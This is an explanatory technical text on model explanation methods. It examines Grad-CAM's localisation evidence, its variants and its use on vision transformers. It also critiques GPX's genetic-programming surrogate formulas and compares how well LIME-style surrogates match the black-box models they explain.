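In 2016 the main evidence for Grad-CAM was that its maps located objects well, even though the networks had not been trained on object locations. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They kept the cells with at least 15% of the map's highest value and drew a box around the largest connected patch. An answer counts as correct only if both the class and the box are right. Top-1 error allows one guess at the class, and top-5 error allows five.

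| Method and network | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM on VGG-16 rebuilt with average pooling | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Pixel gradients on VGG-16 | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| c-MWP on VGG-16 | 70.92% | 63.04% | 30.38% |

The last of these, c-MWP, passes a signal down from the class through the network in a winner-take-all fashion.

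Grad-CAM did 0.69 points better than CAM on the top-1 measure and 1.27 points worse on the top-5 measure. The top-1 advantage seems to come from the classifier. To use CAM on VGG, researchers had to replace its fully connected layers and retrain it, which made it worse at naming the object. Among the pictures that each network classified correctly on its first guess, the CAM box was right for about 64% and the Grad-CAM box for about 62%. So Grad-CAM was no better at placing boxes, but it could explain the more accurate original network without changes, as it was designed to do.

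Selvaraju and colleagues also tested changes to parts of the method. Using one crop of each picture instead of ten, the original version had a top-1 localisation error of 59.65%. Removing the ReLU raised the error to 74.98%. Using the largest gradient in each map instead of the average barely changed it, to 59.96%. Taking the absolute value of each gradient lowered it slightly, to 58.19%, but they thought the maps looked worse and kept the original rule.

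The other test was a pointing game, in which a method scores a hit if the highest point of its map lies on the right object. The original game covers only objects that are in the picture, so a method isn't penalized for highlighting something for an absent class. In the modified game, the methods had to produce maps for a network's top five classes and could reject a class if the map's highest value was below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%.

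These tests measure whether a map covers the object, and a map can do that without showing what the network used. Draelos and Carin give the example of a network that recognises trains by their tracks. A faithful map would highlight the tracks and do badly in a localisation test. They also compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on variants of ResNet and DenseNet, altered so that the two methods would differ. Grad-CAM matched the outlines of objects slightly better. For the ResNet, the area shared by the map and the object averaged 31.8% of the total area they covered with Grad-CAM and 29.1% with HiResCAM. Online workers shown 250 pairs of maps more often called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger and rounder for most classes, but for potted plants they usually found the HiResCAM highlight bigger.

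Some newer papers make nearly the opposite complaint. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) says that Grad-CAM maps are noisy and cover only the most striking part of an object. Both complaints can be true, because Draelos and Carin compare the map with what the network computes, while Dekdegue and colleagues compare it mainly with the whole object. Fusion-CAM removes the weak values from a Grad-CAM map and merges the rest with a map from Score-CAM, which uses each feature map as a mask on the picture and records the resulting score. The merged map covers more of the object, but the method loses much of Grad-CAM's speed because Score-CAM may need a separate run of the network for every feature map. A map that covers a whole dog is also a worse explanation if the network used only the dog's face.

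Other variants change the gradients themselves. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on methods of this kind. Grad-CAM++, for example, gives more weight to strongly positive gradients, which helps when a picture contains several objects of the same class. Integrated Grad-CAM adds up the scores along a path of inputs, because the gradient at the picture itself can be close to zero once the class score has levelled off. Each variant adds further choices, and the review finds no weighting rule that is both faithful and sharp, needs little computation and works on any model.

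### The coarse grid and the choice of layer

The grid is even coarser in a ResNet than in VGG. The final maps usually measure 7 by 7, so each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide instead of 16. The smooth edges of a Grad-CAM blob come from the interpolation and don't show where the evidence stops. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps as a starting point for tracing the outlines of objects, the maps failed to pick out some thin bicycles, and the researchers suspected the grid was too coarse. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dermatologist who needs to check whether the border of a mole is irregular, which a blob over the general area of the mole can't show.

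An earlier layer would give a finer heat map, since its maps may measure 56 by 56, but its filters respond to edges and textures that a cat and a dog have in common. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the heat maps for "tiger cat" got steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers of VGG. Averaging the gradients probably adds to the problem, because it gives each filter a single weight for the whole image. An edge filter may count towards "tiger cat" where it picks up the cat's stripes and against it where it picks up the dog's ear, and a single weight can't represent both effects.

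LayerCAM, another variant reviewed by Eshghi and colleagues, weights each cell by its own positive gradient instead of the average gradient, which makes earlier layers more usable. Domeniconi and colleagues propose RefineCAM, which multiplies detailed maps from early layers by coarse maps from late ones, so fine detail survives mainly where the late layer also shows evidence for the class.

Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in the original paper, adds pixel-level detail using guided backpropagation. This method carries the class score's gradient back to the input picture but, at each ReLU, passes on only positive gradients at positions with positive activations. For a photo of a dog and a cat, it produces a sharp image of whiskers and fur that looks nearly the same for "boxer" and "tiger cat". Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it by this image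 pixel by pixel, so for "tiger cat" the dog disappears and the cat's stripes and pointed ears remain.

The extra detail in the combined picture is less reliable than the blob, even though it makes the picture look much more informative. According to Draelos and Carin, earlier research found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, and that Guided Grad-CAM, unlike plain Grad-CAM, still produces convincing pictures when the network's weights are random. The stripes may therefore appear simply because they are in the photograph.

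Using the last convolutional layer also requires some care. In DenseNet-201, *CASE* (2025) found that fewer than 20 of the last layer's feature maps were active for an average class, compared with several hundred in VGG and ResNet. The explanations from that layer still differed clearly between classes, but using another layer changed their quality. A difference between two networks' Grad-CAM maps may therefore come from the layers used, which is worth checking when comparing the networks.

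### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so Grad-CAM needs a substitute for them. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and turns each patch into a token, which is a list of 768 numbers. It also adds a class token, which does not correspond to any part of the picture. In each of twelve layers, a step called attention mixes information between the tokens. After the last layer, the model computes the class scores from the class token alone.

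The usual adaptation drops the class token and arranges the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid. Each of the tokens' 768 dimensions then supplies one feature map, and both Grad-CAM formulas work as before. The grid is the same size as VGG's, but each cell is less specific to its own part of the image. After several rounds of attention, the token for a patch of sky can carry a lot of information about the aeroplane below it.

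*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how many decisions this leaves open. The last layer's output tokens are a poor choice because only the class token goes on to the classifier. The patch tokens don't affect the score at that point, so their gradients are zero and a map that averages them can be almost blank. A popular library, *pytorch-grad-cam*, instead uses the tokens just before the attention step. Other researchers use the attention values, which record how strongly the class token draws on each patch, and treat each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel) as a feature map. They must also decide whether to average the gradients over the patches or use only the class token's gradient.

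Twelve layers, six places to take the numbers from and two ways of weighting them already give 144 possible maps for one picture and one class. Wall and colleagues computed maps of all these kinds for a photograph of a terrier that ViT-B/16 classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, while others highlighted its surroundings or looked almost like a negative of the dog. The middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last one. This is a reason to try them, but a researcher who tries several layers and keeps the best-looking map is selecting for plausibility.

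Published papers seldom specify which of these maps they show. Wall and colleagues read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or relied on earlier work that had done so, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Those 26 used 13 different adaptations. The sample came from a few open-access sources, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere, but a reader can't reproduce a transformer's heat map from "we used Grad-CAM" alone.

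Eshghi and colleagues point out that an attention value shows how information moves between tokens, but a token can receive a lot of attention without mattering to the final class. They describe another approach, by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, that does not use the Grad-CAM formula. It starts with the class score and passes shares of it back through the layers, including the connections that skip the attention step, while trying to keep the total constant. This follows the structure of a transformer more closely, but it is harder to apply to a new model because each kind of component needs separate rules.

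### Models without a fixed list of classes

Grad-CAM can explain any output that has a gradient, and Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to the probability of a caption. This flexibility matters more with foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. One such model, CLIP, measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. It has no built-in score for "dog", so the user writes a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" and takes the gradient of the match score. Rewording the prompt changes the score and may change the heat map.

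Some models that combine pictures and text compute attention directly between words and image patches, which allows a separate map for each word. Wall and colleagues made such maps for BLIP, a model that judges whether a caption fits a picture, and found that they depended heavily on both the word and the layer. A model like DINO, which learns from pictures without labels, may have no class score. For such models, the FAM method, in the review by Eshghi and colleagues, shows which regions shaped the list of numbers that the model produces for a picture.

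The choice of target also matters for ordinary classifiers. The score for one species of bird depends partly on features such as wings and a beak, which every other species has too. Finer-CAM explains the difference between the scores of two similar classes, so the shared evidence tends to cancel out and the map shifts towards the markings that distinguish them. The user has to choose a second class that is similar to the first, because a comparison with an aeroplane would highlight the wings and beak again.

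Some recent methods also use a second model, such as SAM, which outlines objects in pictures, to improve a classifier's maps. Eshghi and colleagues warn that such a map partly reflects where SAM draws the object's edges. They ask researchers to report any outside model or prompt along with the layer, the target score, the rescaling and the thresholds. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a crisp outline in the heat map came from the classifier.

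## How does GPX evolve a formula for one prediction?

LIME's surrogate is always a weighted sum, so LIME only has to find the weights. GPX also has to find the form of the formula. It does this with genetic programming, a method John Koza developed in the early 1990s. The software makes many random formulas, then builds new formulas mostly from parts of the better ones.

### Formulas as trees

Genetic programming stores each formula as an expression tree. In the tree for a × b + 2, the plus sign is at the top. One branch leads to the constant 2, and the other leads to a multiplication sign with the leaves a and b. Each sign, variable and constant is a node, so this tree has five nodes.

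Trees are convenient because the software can replace any branch with another and still have a valid formula. Cutting and pasting the written formula could produce nonsense such as "a × + 2". A tree could still divide by zero, so gplearn, the Python library that GPX uses, sets the result of a division to 1 whenever the divisor is between −0.001 and 0.001.

Suppose a black box with two inputs, a and b, returns 4, 6 and 5 at the points (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 1). The search starts with random formulas and measures each one's fitness, which here is its average absolute error.

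| Formula | Outputs at the three points | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 3, 4, 4 | 1.33 |
| b + 2 | 4, 4, 3 | 1.33 |
| a × b | 2, 4, 3 | 2.00 |
| a − b | −1, 0, 2 | 4.67 |

The software then chooses each parent by tournament, picking a few formulas at random and taking the one with the lowest error. A mediocre formula can win if the others picked are worse, as a × b would against a − b.

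Crossover needs two tournaments. The software replaces a random branch of the first winner with a random branch of the second. If the winners are b + 2 and a × b, it might replace the b in the first formula with the whole of the second, giving a × b + 2, which matches all three outputs exactly. Most crossovers don't turn out this well. According to Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, researchers have long argued about whether crossover is worthwhile, because swapping random branches can easily produce a formula that is worse than both parents.

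Mutation changes a single tournament winner, and gplearn's *Introduction to GP* describes three kinds:

- Subtree mutation replaces a random branch with a new random one, so b + 2 might become (a − 1) / b + 2.
- Hoist mutation replaces a branch with a smaller piece of itself, so a × b + 2 might become a + 2. Its purpose is to shorten formulas.
- Point mutation swaps single nodes and keeps the shape of the tree, so b + 2 might become b × 2 or a + 2.

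Some winners go into the next generation unchanged. The software repeats the cycle for a fixed number of generations or until a formula reaches a target error.

### From the noise set to the formula

GPX draws the m points of its noise set from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on the input x in every column. The outputs of the black box g at these points are the targets for the search, which aims to find

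f* = argmin over f in F of d( [f(s₁), …, f(s_m)], [g(s₁), …, g(s_m)] )

where F is the set of formulas allowed, s₁ to s_m are the points in the noise set, and d is a distance, usually the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared difference). Ferreira and colleagues used 1,000 points per explanation in their main experiments. Once the black box has processed those points, the search no longer needs it.

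This objective has no proximity kernel, so every point in the noise set counts equally, and only the spread of the noise determines how near the points are to the input. Ferreira and colleagues give the covariance matrix of the noise as σ times the identity matrix, with σ "measured on training data", which leaves the spread unclear. They may have used each column's standard deviation. The noise set would then be as wide as the training data, but centred on the input. With the 13 columns of the Boston data, about 7 of the 1,000 points would lie within one standard deviation of the input in every column.

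However, the diagonal of a covariance matrix holds variances, which are squared standard deviations. If σ is a standard deviation, the formula taken literally gives the noise in each column a standard deviation of √σ. For nitric oxides, where σ is 0.12, that would be 0.35, and some points would have negative nitric oxide levels. A single σ for all columns would be even stranger, because UofSC Libraries' *Quantitative Analysis* gives standard deviations in the Boston data from 0.12 for nitric oxides to 169 for the property tax rate. Anyone reproducing a GPX explanation needs to know which version of the formula GPX used.

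Like LIME's software for tables, GPX draws each column independently. Industrial land and nitric oxides have a correlation of 0.76 in the Boston data, according to Anaconda's *Using statistics*, but none in the noise set. This makes it easier for the search to separate their effects, but it also means the forest must predict prices for heavily industrial towns with clean air, which were rare in its training data.

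If the black box is a classifier, it may assign every point in the noise set to the same class. A constant formula then imitates it perfectly on those points but explains nothing. *Evolutionary Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* (Zhou and Hu, 2023) describes a method called LORE, which instead uses a genetic algorithm to generate nearby points on both sides of the class boundary and then fits a decision tree to them.

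When the noise set does cross a boundary, the formula can describe it. Ferreira and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has two inputs, for which GPX returned

x₁ + (x₀ − (−9.558))

gplearn's classifier predicts one class when the formula's result is positive and the other when it is negative, so the boundary is the straight line x₀ + x₁ = −9.558. GPX can therefore return a linear surrogate when one fits well enough.

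### A small search with a light penalty

Ferreira and colleagues list only a few settings and leave the rest at gplearn's defaults, which the table takes from gplearn's *API reference*.

| Setting | GPX | gplearn default |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in each generation | 100 | 1,000 |
| Crossover | 70% | 90% |
| Hoist mutation | 5% | 1% |
| Point mutation | 10% | 1% |
| Subtree mutation | 1% | 1% |
| Copied unchanged | 14% | 7% |
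| Range of constants | −100 to 100 | −1 to 1 |
| Generations | 20 | 20 |
| Formulas in each tournament | 20 | 20 |
| Operations | + − × ÷ | + − × ÷ |
| Length penalty | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The GPX paper gives a "search interval" of −100 to 100, which is most likely the range of constants. The default error measure for regression is the mean absolute error, so the search may not have minimized the root-mean-square error in the paper's objective.

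With 100 formulas and 20 generations, GPX tries about 2,000 formulas per explanation, some of them repeats. For the Boston data, there are 70,304 ways to join three variables with two operations, even without constants. The search also settles quickly, because the best formula in a population of 100 enters about a fifth of the tournaments and wins all of those. With gplearn's default population, it would enter only about one in fifty. Larger tournaments find good formulas sooner, but smaller ones keep more variety in the population, which may eventually lead to a better formula.

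Point mutation's 10% share adds limited variety because it often leaves a formula unchanged. By default, each node has only a 5% chance of being swapped, so a five-node formula stays the same 77% of the time.

The length penalty is meant to prevent bloat, the tendency of formulas to grow without fitting much better. During tournaments, gplearn adds 0.001 to a formula's error for each node. The Boston prices are in thousands of dollars, so each node counts as much as one dollar of average error. A longer formula can therefore beat a much simpler one that is only slightly less accurate. gplearn also makes the final choice on error alone, without the penalty. The three formulas in the paper's case studies are all short, but these settings don't guarantee that others will be.

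### What a formula adds and what it can hide

A formula can multiply variables, so it can show that the effect of one depends on another. A single product term is enough to reproduce all four probabilities in the "not good" example exactly, which LIME's weighted sum could not do. A formula can also contain ratios, and its slopes can change from place to place. For the first Boston house, whose formula is (pupil–teacher ratio)² × nitric oxides / 28.390, the derivative with respect to the pupil–teacher ratio is

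(pupil–teacher ratio) × nitric oxides / 14.195

so the same change in the ratio moves the price more where pollution is higher.

GPX also chooses the variables itself, without a limit like LIME's K. The formula for the first house uses two of the 13 columns. But a variable's absence is only weak evidence that the forest doesn't use it, since a search this small may never have included it in a useful combination. For example, neither Boston formula contains the number of rooms, even though its correlation with price, 0.696, is the second strongest in a list on Mintlify, a software documentation host.

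Longer formulas are harder to read, and the number of nodes roughly measures how much harder. Aldeia describes another measure that assigns each operation a difficulty and multiplies these up through the tree, so nested operations count for more. Researchers have not agreed on one measure. Different trees can also represent equivalent formulas. For example, the formula for the two-input classifier subtracts a negative number where it could have added a positive one.

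Different formulas that fit about equally well are more of a problem. Near the point (1, 1), x × y and x + y − 1 give almost the same outputs. At (1.1, 1.1), the first gives 1.21 and the second 1.20. A reader would take the first to mean that the two variables interact and the second to mean that they don't. GPX returns only one formula, so the reader doesn't learn that another fit almost as well.

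Zhou and Hu recommend evolving explanations for accuracy and simplicity at the same time. Such a search can return a series of formulas, each the most accurate for its length, so the user can see how much each extra term improves the fit.

### Two Boston houses

Ferreira and colleagues conclude from the two Boston formulas that the pupil–teacher ratio matters for the price of both houses and has more influence on the second. They did not publish the data for either house, but putting typical values into the formulas is a useful check. The calculations from here on are not from their paper.

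Each "house" in the Boston data is a census tract. Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset* gives the price as the median value of the tract's owner-occupied homes, in thousands of dollars, and dates the data collection to the early 1970s. The average tract has a pupil–teacher ratio of 18.46, a nitric oxide concentration of 0.55 and a price of 22.53.

With those averages, the first formula gives 18.46² × 0.55 / 28.390 = 6.6, or $6,600. Even the highest values in the data, 22 for the ratio and 0.87 for nitric oxides, give $14,800. Three quarters of the tracts have prices above $17,000, so the formula can match the forest only if the first house was among the cheapest, which it may well have been. A ratio of 20.2 and nitric oxides of 0.7, for example, would give about $10,100.

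The second formula was

price ≈ industrial land / lower-status residents + pupil–teacher ratio

where industrial land is the percentage of a town's area in non-retail business use. "Lower status" is the original study's term, and it combines the share of adults without some high school education with the share of male workers who were labourers. With the averages of 11.14 and 12.65 for these columns, the formula gives 0.88 + 18.46 = 19.34. The pupil–teacher ratio supplies $18,460 of the $19,340.

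This looks suspicious because the ratio happens to be about the same size as a Boston price in thousands of dollars. The middle half of the tracts have ratios from 17.4 to 20.2 and prices from 17.0 to 25.0. The slopes look wrong too. The table compares each slope at average values with the slope of a straight line fitted to all 506 tracts, which is the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations. The correlations come from Mintlify and Anaconda.

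| House | Change in one variable | Price change in the formula | Price change along the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pupil–teacher ratio up by 1 | +$720 | −$2,200 |
| First | Nitric oxides up by 0.1 | +$1,200 | −$3,300 |
| Second | Pupil–teacher ratio up by 1 | +$1,000 | −$2,200 |
| Second | Industrial land up by 1 point | +$79 | −$650 |
| Second | Lower-status residents up by 1 point | −$70 | −$950 |

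Four of the five slopes have the opposite sign, and the fifth is far too shallow. The slope for nitric oxides is especially odd. *Hedonic housing prices and the demand for clean air* (Harrison and Rubinfeld, 1978) used these data to estimate what households would pay for cleaner air, and found that the damage from pollution grew as pollution rose.

The formulas could still describe the forest correctly near these two tracts, because the fitted lines cover the whole data set and don't hold the other variables fixed. But the simplest explanation, at least for the second house, is that the formula needed a number near 20 and the pupil–teacher ratio was available.

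This is more likely in gplearn because it draws constants at random, and its mutations swap one constant for another instead of adjusting it gradually. Many newer systems tune each formula's constants with a separate procedure, as Aldeia explains. Suppose the forest's price doesn't depend on the pupil–teacher ratio near the second house, and the noise in this column has the same standard deviation as the data, 2.16. Using the ratio in place of the ideal constant then adds as much squared error as a constant that is off by 2.16. A random constant between −100 and 100 has only about a 2% chance of being that close. gplearn's introduction describes a similar failure, in which the constants are too small to reach the target and the best formula fills up with irrelevant additions.

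The claim that the ratio has more influence on the second house also depends on how one measures influence. The slope is always 1 in the second formula, while in the first it is 0.72 at average values but almost exactly 1 at a ratio of 20.2 and nitric oxides of 0.7. In percentage terms, raising the ratio by 10% raises the first price by 21% and the second, at average values, by about 9.5%.

### A diabetes patient

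The formula for the diabetes patient was

progression ≈ −67.934 × S6 + bmi + 158.525

and its meaning depends on the units. Ferreira and colleagues took the data from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. Its page for the data set, scikit-learn's *load_diabetes*, gives a range of 25 to 346 for the progression score and describes a scaled version of the data, in which every feature lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The library added the option of loading unscaled values only in a later version.

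The formula is good evidence that they used the scaled data. S6 is blood sugar, according to OpenML, a public collection of data sets. With an ordinary body mass index of 26 and a blood sugar of 90 milligrams per decilitre, the formula would give a progression score of about −5,930, which is impossible. With scaled values, the result stays near 158.5, well inside the range of the scores.

But in scaled data, the bmi term can add or subtract at most 0.2 points, so moving a patient from the highest body mass index in the data to the lowest would reduce the predicted score by less than 0.4 points, on a scale that covers 321. The constant 158.525 supplies nearly all of the prediction. The formula therefore does not support Ferreira and colleagues' conclusion that a lower body mass index matters for this patient. The forest may still rely on body mass index, but the formula would not show it.

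The light length penalty could explain why such a term survived. The variable and its plus sign together add a penalty of 0.002 points, so the term only has to reduce the average error by slightly more than that to help the formula in a tournament.

S6 has a larger but still small effect. Each scaled column has a standard deviation of 1/√442, or about 0.048, so a rise of one standard deviation in blood sugar lowers the predicted score by 3.2 points. This is surprising for diabetes, since it means higher blood sugar goes with slower progression.

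### How a close fit can have the wrong slope

Suppose a formula is perfect except that the slope for one variable is wrong by an amount δ. If the noise in that variable has a standard deviation s, and the formula is still right at the centre of the noise set, then

root-mean-square error = |δ| × s

A small error over the noise set therefore limits how wrong the slope can be, but the limit is loose when s is small. For scaled blood sugar, s is 0.048, so the slope could be wrong by 67.9 with an error of only 3.2 points. Even if the forest ignored this patient's blood sugar, the formula could still come within 3.2 points of the forest's predictions on average. For the second Boston house, a slope of +1 for a variable with no effect would likewise add an error of $2,160 if nothing else were wrong. The paper reports average errors for groups of data sets but none for these three formulas, so readers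 can't tell how wrong their slopes could be.

A user who can run the black box can check a slope directly. For the second house, the user would run the forest with a pupil–teacher ratio of 17 and again with 20, keeping the other 12 columns the same. The formula predicts a rise of $3,000. If the forest's price stays level or falls, the formula has the wrong slope for that house, even if it fits the noise set well. The change in the ratio should be about as large as the spread of the noise, because a random forest's output moves in steps and a very small change may not reach the next one. Repeating the test from several points in the noise set would show whether the slope holds across the neighbourhood or only at the house.

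## Do more flexible surrogates imitate the classifier better?

More flexible surrogates usually imitate a model better than LIME's weighted sum. It is hard to say how much better, because most comparisons change the sample points along with the surrogate. Few comparisons also measure whether a person can still read the result.

### The GPX benchmark

Ferreira and colleagues compared GPX with LIME and a decision tree on 20 tabular data sets, ten for two-class classification and ten for regression. As black boxes, they used random forests, deep neural networks and support vector machines, which place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. They trained each model on 80% of the rows and picked 100 of the remaining rows at random, which gave 6,000 predictions to explain. For each prediction, all three surrogates used the same noise set of 1,000 points.

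For classification, the score is the share of noise points to which the surrogate and the black box assigned the same class. For regression, the score is an error, so lower is better. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Surrogate | Agreement (classification) | Error (regression) |
|---|---|---|
| GPX | 0.899 (0.130) | 0.065 (0.508) |
| Decision tree | 0.852 (0.104) | 0.083 (0.329) |
| LIME | 0.658 (0.334) | 7.577 (36.913) |

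GPX and the tree both did far better than LIME. The difference between GPX and the tree was statistically significant on classification (p < 10^−50) but not on regression (p = 0.33 after correction for multiple tests). However, the classification test treats 3,000 predictions as independent, although they come from 30 trained models on ten data sets. A few data sets could account for the whole gap, but the paper prints only overall averages and refers readers to a GitHub repository for the complete results and scripts.

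The comparison with the tree also depends on a setting that the paper leaves out. The paper's definitions use the same noise set to fit each surrogate and to score it. A tree that splits until each leaf holds a single point reproduces all 1,000 outputs, so it would get a perfect score on both measures. The trees in the benchmark scored lower, so Ferreira and colleagues must have limited their size or scored them on other points. If they limited the size, a looser limit would have let the tree beat GPX. Scoring on the fitting points should matter much less for GPX and LIME, because a short formula or a weighted sum can't memorise 1,000 points.

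An agreement of 0.899 is also hard to judge without a baseline, since a formula that always predicts the same class scores 0.95 when 95% of a noise set falls in that class. This could easily happen with unbalanced data such as Ozone Level Detection, one of the ten classification sets, but the paper doesn't report how well a constant formula would score.

Ferreira and colleagues call their regression measure the root-mean-square error, but their formula averages the squared differences without taking the root. If the software followed the formula, LIME's average error was 117 times GPX's in squared terms, or about 11 times after taking the root. The ten targets also have very different units, including dollars for house prices. An average error of 0.065 is plausible only if the researchers rescaled the targets, which the paper does not mention.

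LIME's standard deviation of 36.9 is almost five times its mean. Errors can't be negative, so a spread this wide means that a minority of very poor fits account for most of the average. For example, an error of 187 in 4% of cases and zero in the rest would give the same mean and standard deviation. GPX's errors are even more skewed relative to their mean, and an error of 4 in 1.6% of cases and zero in the rest would match its figures. Medians would have been a better measure of a typical explanation from either method.

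### Why LIME did so badly

The classification scores suggest that LIME's linear form was not its only problem. With two classes, a surrogate that always predicts the more common class agrees with the black box on at least half the points. If LIME had always done at least that well, its scores would all lie between 0.5 and 1, and with a mean of 0.658 their standard deviation could not exceed 0.23, but the reported figure is 0.334. Some scores must therefore have been 0.33 or lower, in which case reversing every prediction would have given a better surrogate. A linear surrogate fitted to the same 1,000 points should almost never do that badly.

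The paper describes LIME only as a regularised linear regression and does not explain how its output became a prediction. LIME fits a probability, so converting its output to a class required choosing a cut-off and keeping track of which class the probability referred to. If Ferreira and colleagues let the released software generate its own perturbations, which cover the whole range of the training data, they also fitted LIME to the model's behaviour in one region and tested it in another.

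Binning would have put LIME at a further disadvantage. If a model's output rises steadily with body mass index and the patient's value falls in a middle bin, LIME codes values above and below that bin as zero, so it has to predict the same output for the heaviest and lightest patients. The software also keeps only ten components by default, while Hill-Valley, another of the classification sets, has 100 columns.

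Ferreira and colleagues conclude that a linear model is not always an adequate local approximation. This is surely true, but they needed a fourth surrogate to show it, an ordinary linear regression on the raw noise points. In the doctoral thesis *Investigação da programação genética para explicabilidade em modelos de aprendizado de máquina*, Ferreira (2024) makes the milder claim that GPX "rivals or surpasses" methods such as LIME on fidelity.

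### Better points or a better surrogate?

A newer paper, *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025), includes something close to the missing test. It compares LIME, which draws points widely and gives the distant ones less weight, with two methods that share a different sampling scheme. Both pick a random direction from the input and then a random distance, using the proximity kernel to make short distances more likely. LEMON still fits a linear surrogate, while HF-LIME, the paper's own method, fits multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS).

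MARS builds its surrogate from hinge functions. The hinge (x − t)₊ equals x − t when x is above the threshold t and zero otherwise, so adding a hinge lets the slope change at t. Products of hinges can represent interactions between columns.

Shrestha and colleagues tested the surrogates on five data sets, with three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths. They scored each surrogate on 50,000 newly generated points, using the root-mean-square error of the predicted probability. On average, LEMON, which uses a linear surrogate, had 47% lower error than LIME, and HF-LIME, which uses the more flexible MARS, had 65% lower error. LEMON therefore achieved nearly three quarters of HF-LIME's improvement without a more flexible surrogate.

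| Data set, black box and kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, random forest, 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Diabetes, neural network, 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| Diabetes, neural network, LIME's default | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Wine, neural network, LIME's default | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Breast cancer, neural network, LIME's default | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |

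LIME's error of 0.985 in the last row is very high, since a surrogate that predicted 0.5 everywhere could never have an error above 0.5. The linear form can't be the reason, because LEMON's surrogate is also linear and had an error of only 0.228. The region is probably the cause. At LIME's loose default width, many test points probably lay outside the range in which LIME makes its perturbations.

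The benefit of MARS itself depended on the black box. At the default width, HF-LIME's error was between 27% and 48% lower than LEMON's for the random forests. For the neural networks, it ranged from 26% lower to 26% higher. A linear surrogate may be enough in a small region. LEMON's error for the diabetes network fell from 0.145 at the default width to 0.015 at a width of 0.1, a typical miss of 1.5 percentage points.

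Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested a different flexible surrogate, the neural decision tree, in a LIME variant called NDT-LIME. NDT-LIME first fits an ordinary decision tree to the perturbations and rewrites it as a small neural network. It then replaces each yes-or-no split with a gradual one and adjusts all the thresholds and leaf values together to improve the fit. The black box was a neural network with four hidden layers. The table shows R² on perturbed samples for four surrogates, including GLIME, a linear variant of LIME that samples a larger share of its points near the input.

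| Data set | LIME (linear) | GLIME (linear) | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.825 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.640 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.420 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.510 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.590 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.465 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.907 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
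| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree fitted better than the ordinary tree on all eight data sets and better than standard LIME on seven. But average R² rose from 0.51 for LIME to 0.66 for GLIME and 0.75 for the neural tree, so a linear surrogate with better sampling achieved almost two thirds of the neural tree's gain over LIME. The comparison with GLIME is rougher than the one with LEMON, because R² depends on the region that each method samples, and GLIME's region may be easier to fit.

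The strongest evidence for flexibility comes from California Housing, where no change of sampling brought a linear surrogate close to 0.960. But on Ames Housing, the neural tree did worse than standard LIME and all ten other LIME variants in the comparison. A likely reason is that many of the 80 columns in Ames push the price steadily up or down. A weighted sum can follow each such trend with one weight, while a tree needs many splits.

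Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also varied the depth of the black box. They report that the linear surrogate's R² often dropped below 0.2 once the network had three or more hidden layers, while the neural tree kept a good fit. Depth alone can't explain the drop, though, because the network in their main tests had four hidden layers and LIME still reached 0.886 on Diabetes.

### Evolving the points instead of the formula

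LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations) also uses evolution, but to choose the sample points. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, start a genetic algorithm with many copies of the input x. In each of ten generations, the algorithm keeps the best points, swaps values between pairs of them and replaces some values at random. When it is looking for neighbours in the same class as x, the score of a candidate z is

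[1 if z has the same class as x] + (1 − distance from x) − [1 if z is identical to x]

with distances scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A close neighbour in the same class scores almost 2, the input itself scores 1, and any point in the other class scores less than 1. A second run rewards points in the other class instead. In most of the experiments the two runs together produced 1,000 points, so the surrogate had examples from both sides of the class boundary.

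LORE then fits an ordinary decision tree to these points and extracts from it a rule and a set of counterfactuals, which are changes to the input that would reverse the decision. In one of the paper's examples, a bank refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The clerk's path through the tree gives the rule "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, refuse". To find the counterfactuals, LORE takes all the paths that end in approval and keeps those that require the fewest changes. Here two paths require only one change each, an income above 900 or a different job.

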